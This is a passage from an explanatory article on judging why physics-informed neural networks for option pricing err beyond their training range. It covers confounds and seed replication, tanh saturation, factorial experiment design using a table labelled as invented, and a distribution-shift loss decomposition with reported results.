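| 1.6 to 3, last 40% of the year | 0.454 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

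At prices from 3 to 5, the error fell from 60% of the option's typical value to 7%. The improvement was much smaller below the training range, where the option is almost worthless and both networks' errors were small.

However, the two networks in the table differ in size and in the use of distillation as well as in the three remedies. Distillation alone lowered in-domain error by 45% when Bounja and colleagues compared two networks of the teacher's size. This is the paper's only test that removes a single component, and it doesn't involve the three remedies.

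Comparing the tuned and untuned students would be fairer, but the paper gives no figures for the untuned student in these five regions. At the largest distances, the untuned student did worse than the teacher, so its small size and distillation probably don't explain the improvement. The remedies together may then have reduced the student's error about tenfold, though this estimate is rough because it combines a median error above 4.5 with a root-mean-square error between 3 and 5.

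Chance could also have contributed. The table gives one value for each network and region, with no spread across seeds. Each value comes from a grid of 16,000 test points, but all the points were evaluated on a single trained network. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such observations as independent. For a claim about a training method, the independent unit is the training run, so the 16,000 points count as one observation.

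Bounja and colleagues also do not report the tuned student's in-domain error, so a better fit between 0.5 and 1.5 could account for some of the gain outside that range.

### A cause that the study did not test

Judging from the shape of the solution, the activation function may explain much of the error, but the study did not test this.

When the share price is far above the strike, the owner will almost certainly use the option. Its value is then very close to the share price minus a nearly constant amount, so it rises along a nearly straight line with a slope of 1. Extending the tangent from the edge of the training range at 1.5 would give an error of at most 0.03 at a price of 5, much less than the tuned student's error of 0.202. But tanh units saturate, so both networks' predictions must eventually level off while the true value keeps rising.

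The size of the errors is consistent with this explanation. A prediction that follows the true value up to some price and then stays flat would match the teacher's error between 3 and 5 if it levelled off at about 2.3, and the tuned student's if it levelled off at about 4.4. The remedies could therefore have worked by raising the price at which the prediction levels off. Predictions with other shapes could produce the same errors, so plots of the predictions would be more informative.

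A direct test would replace tanh with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is smooth and grows roughly linearly for large z. ReLU would be unsuitable because its second derivative is zero away from its corner, which removes the second-derivative term from the equation. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* reports that physics-informed networks are highly sensitive to the choice of activation function. Bounja and colleagues switched from tanh to SiLU, which also grows roughly linearly, to improve the accuracy and speed of a student network trained on a fluid-flow problem. They tested it only inside the training domain.

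### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment tests every combination of its factors. Three remedies, each on or off, give eight combinations. The errors in this table are invented to show how the analysis works.

| Weighted sampling | Huber loss | Gradual physics term | Error at prices 3 to 5 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 2.0 |
| On | Off | Off | 1.8 |
| Off | On | Off | 2.0 |
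| On | On | Off | 1.8 |
| Off | Off | On | 1.0 |
| On | Off | On | 0.2 |
| Off | On | On | 1.0 |
| On | On | On | 0.2 |

The three remedies together reduce the error by 1.8, but Huber loss has no effect in any row. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows could easily credit it with part of the reduction.

The textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* defines a factor's main effect as the average result with the factor on minus the average with it off. The average is 1.0 with weighted sampling and 1.5 without it, so its main effect is −0.5. The average is 0.6 with the gradual physics term and 1.9 without it, for a main effect of −1.3. Huber loss has a main effect of zero.

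Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In this example, weighted sampling lowers the error by 0.8 when the physics term enters gradually, but by only 0.2 when it doesn't. The chapter defines the interaction as half the difference between these two effects, which is −0.3 here.

Changing one remedy at a time would not show their combined effect, a reduction in error of 1.8, because each remedy works better when the other is present. Adding only weighted sampling to the untuned network lowers the error by 0.2, and adding only the gradual physics term lowers it by 1.0, a total of 1.2. Removing only weighted sampling from the fully tuned network raises the error by 0.8, and removing only the gradual physics term raises it by 1.6, a total of 2.4.

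Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale used for the error. If the error starts at 2 and each of two remedies halves it, either remedy alone reduces it to 1, and both together reduce it to 0.5. The second remedy removes only 0.5 after the first has removed 1, so there is an interaction in the raw errors but not in their logarithms. Logarithms are usually the better choice because extrapolation errors can vary by a factor of ten or more. The interaction in the invented table remains on the log scale, because weighted sampling cuts the error by 10% without the gradual physics term and by 80% with it.

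#### How many runs

If runs that differ only in their seed have standard deviation s, and each of the eight combinations has m runs, the standard error of every main effect and interaction is

√(4s² / 8m)

With s = 0.3, this is 0.21 for one seed per combination and 0.07 for ten. An interaction of −0.3 could easily be due to chance with one seed but is very unlikely to be with ten. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds.

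Ten seeds per combination would require 80 runs. Each main effect would be estimated by comparing 40 runs with the other 40, using all 80. Splitting the 80 runs equally among the untuned network and three networks with one remedy each would mean comparing only 20 runs with 20 others. The standard error would rise to 0.09, and the experiment couldn't detect interactions.

The teacher's residual determines the sampling weights, and the teacher's predictions are part of the student's loss. If all 80 students learned from the same teacher, the results might therefore reflect a peculiarity of that network. Training a new teacher for each seed and using it for all eight combinations would avoid this.

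The experimenter also has to account for differences in in-domain error. One option is to stop every run when its error between 0.5 and 1.5 reaches the same value, such as 0.0025, and to report how many runs never reach it. But this can hide the benefit of a remedy that works by improving the fit inside the training domain. Reporting results both at a matched in-domain error and after a fixed number of steps would separate that benefit from any specific effect on extrapolation.

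#### From remedies to causes

Such an experiment would show which remedies work, but a remedy can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Introducing the physics term gradually might help without lowering the curvature, so the experimenter would also have to measure the curvature in every run and vary it separately. Placing more points near the 1.5 edge would test the idea about sparse points near the boundaries more directly than weighting by the residual does.

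Adding the activation function as a fourth factor would double the number of combinations to 16. If saturation causes most of the error, the error should be small in all eight softplus combinations, and the three remedies should matter much less with softplus than with tanh.

Experiments of this size are practical. In *Physics-Informed Tracking (PIT)*, Hovad and Engsig-Karup (2026) trained networks to follow a ball in simulated videos. They varied six factors and ran each of the 64 combinations four times, for 256 runs in total. The training and test videos had the same range of motions, so the study didn't test extrapolation, but one of its results shows why repeated runs matter.

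One experiment compared otherwise identical networks with and without a loss term that penalises physically impossible paths. With clean videos, the average error was 1.14 pixels without the term and 1.12 with it. With noisy videos, the average error was 29.5 pixels without the term and 1.2 with it. This large apparent interaction between the loss term and noise may come from a single run. The four noisy runs without the term had a standard deviation of 56.6 pixels. That standard deviation and the 29.5-pixel average are what one would get if three runs had errors of about 1.2 pixels and the fourth failed completely, with an error of about 114. One failure in four runs, compared with none in four, is weak evidence that the term prevents failures.

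### Dividing the loss by how the data changed

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) keeps the trained model fixed and divides the increase in its loss according to how the data changed between training and use.

Let P be the distribution of inputs in training and Q the distribution in use. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x under the relation between input and output that held in training, and R_Q(x) the average loss under the relation that holds in use. The method also needs a distribution C of inputs common to both situations. If p and q are the densities of P and Q, the density of C is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is small wherever either p or q is small. Writing E_P, E_Q and E_C for averages over the three distributions, the increase in loss is

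E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_C[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_C[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_C[R_Q])

The three terms on the right measure, in order:

- how much harder the common inputs are than the average training input;
- how much the loss on common inputs rises because the relation has changed;
- how much worse the model does on the inputs it meets in use, including those that were rare or absent in training, than on the common ones.

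The terms add up exactly because the intermediate averages cancel. Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a second model to tell training inputs from new ones. Examples that this model can't clearly assign to either group count as common to both and get more weight. The method needs some labelled examples from the new situation, but fewer than training a new model would.

They tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job, and on networks that classify land use in satellite images. The table gives the loss of accuracy attributed to each term, in percentage points.

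| Case | Harder common inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: trained in West Virginia, used in Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Jobs: trained only on people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Jobs: trained on too many people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images: ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
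| Satellite images: features trained to look alike | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Cai and colleagues set up the job-prediction cases, so they knew what had changed, and the method assigned most of the loss correctly. The remedies it suggested also improved accuracy. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Where the training data included other ages but too many young people, reweighting the existing examples raised it from 69% to 80%.

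The satellite results show that the cause to which the method attributes a loss depends on how the inputs are described. Cai and colleagues applied the method to the networks' internal features instead of the images. One network had been trained to make its features look the same for old and new images. It lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary network, roughly 7 points, but the method attributed most of the loss to the changed relation instead of the input terms. The features looked alike in both sets of images, but their relation to the correct labels still differed.

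*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that gives more detail by searching for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen unacceptably, then looking for the variables whose changes explain the fall.

The decomposition doesn't apply to the option-pricing results at prices from 3 to 5. The training prices stop at 1.5, so no price occurs in both distributions, and C doesn't exist. Cai and colleagues say their method is invalid in such cases.

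Testing on prices from 1 to 5 would overlap with the training range between 1 and 1.5, but the result would not show why the networks lose accuracy. The Black–Scholes equation holds at every price, so the changed-relation term would be zero. The networks' errors between 1 and 1.5 are tiny, so nearly all the loss of accuracy would count as coming from unseen inputs, whether it came from sparse boundary points, the choice of loss function, high curvature or saturating units.
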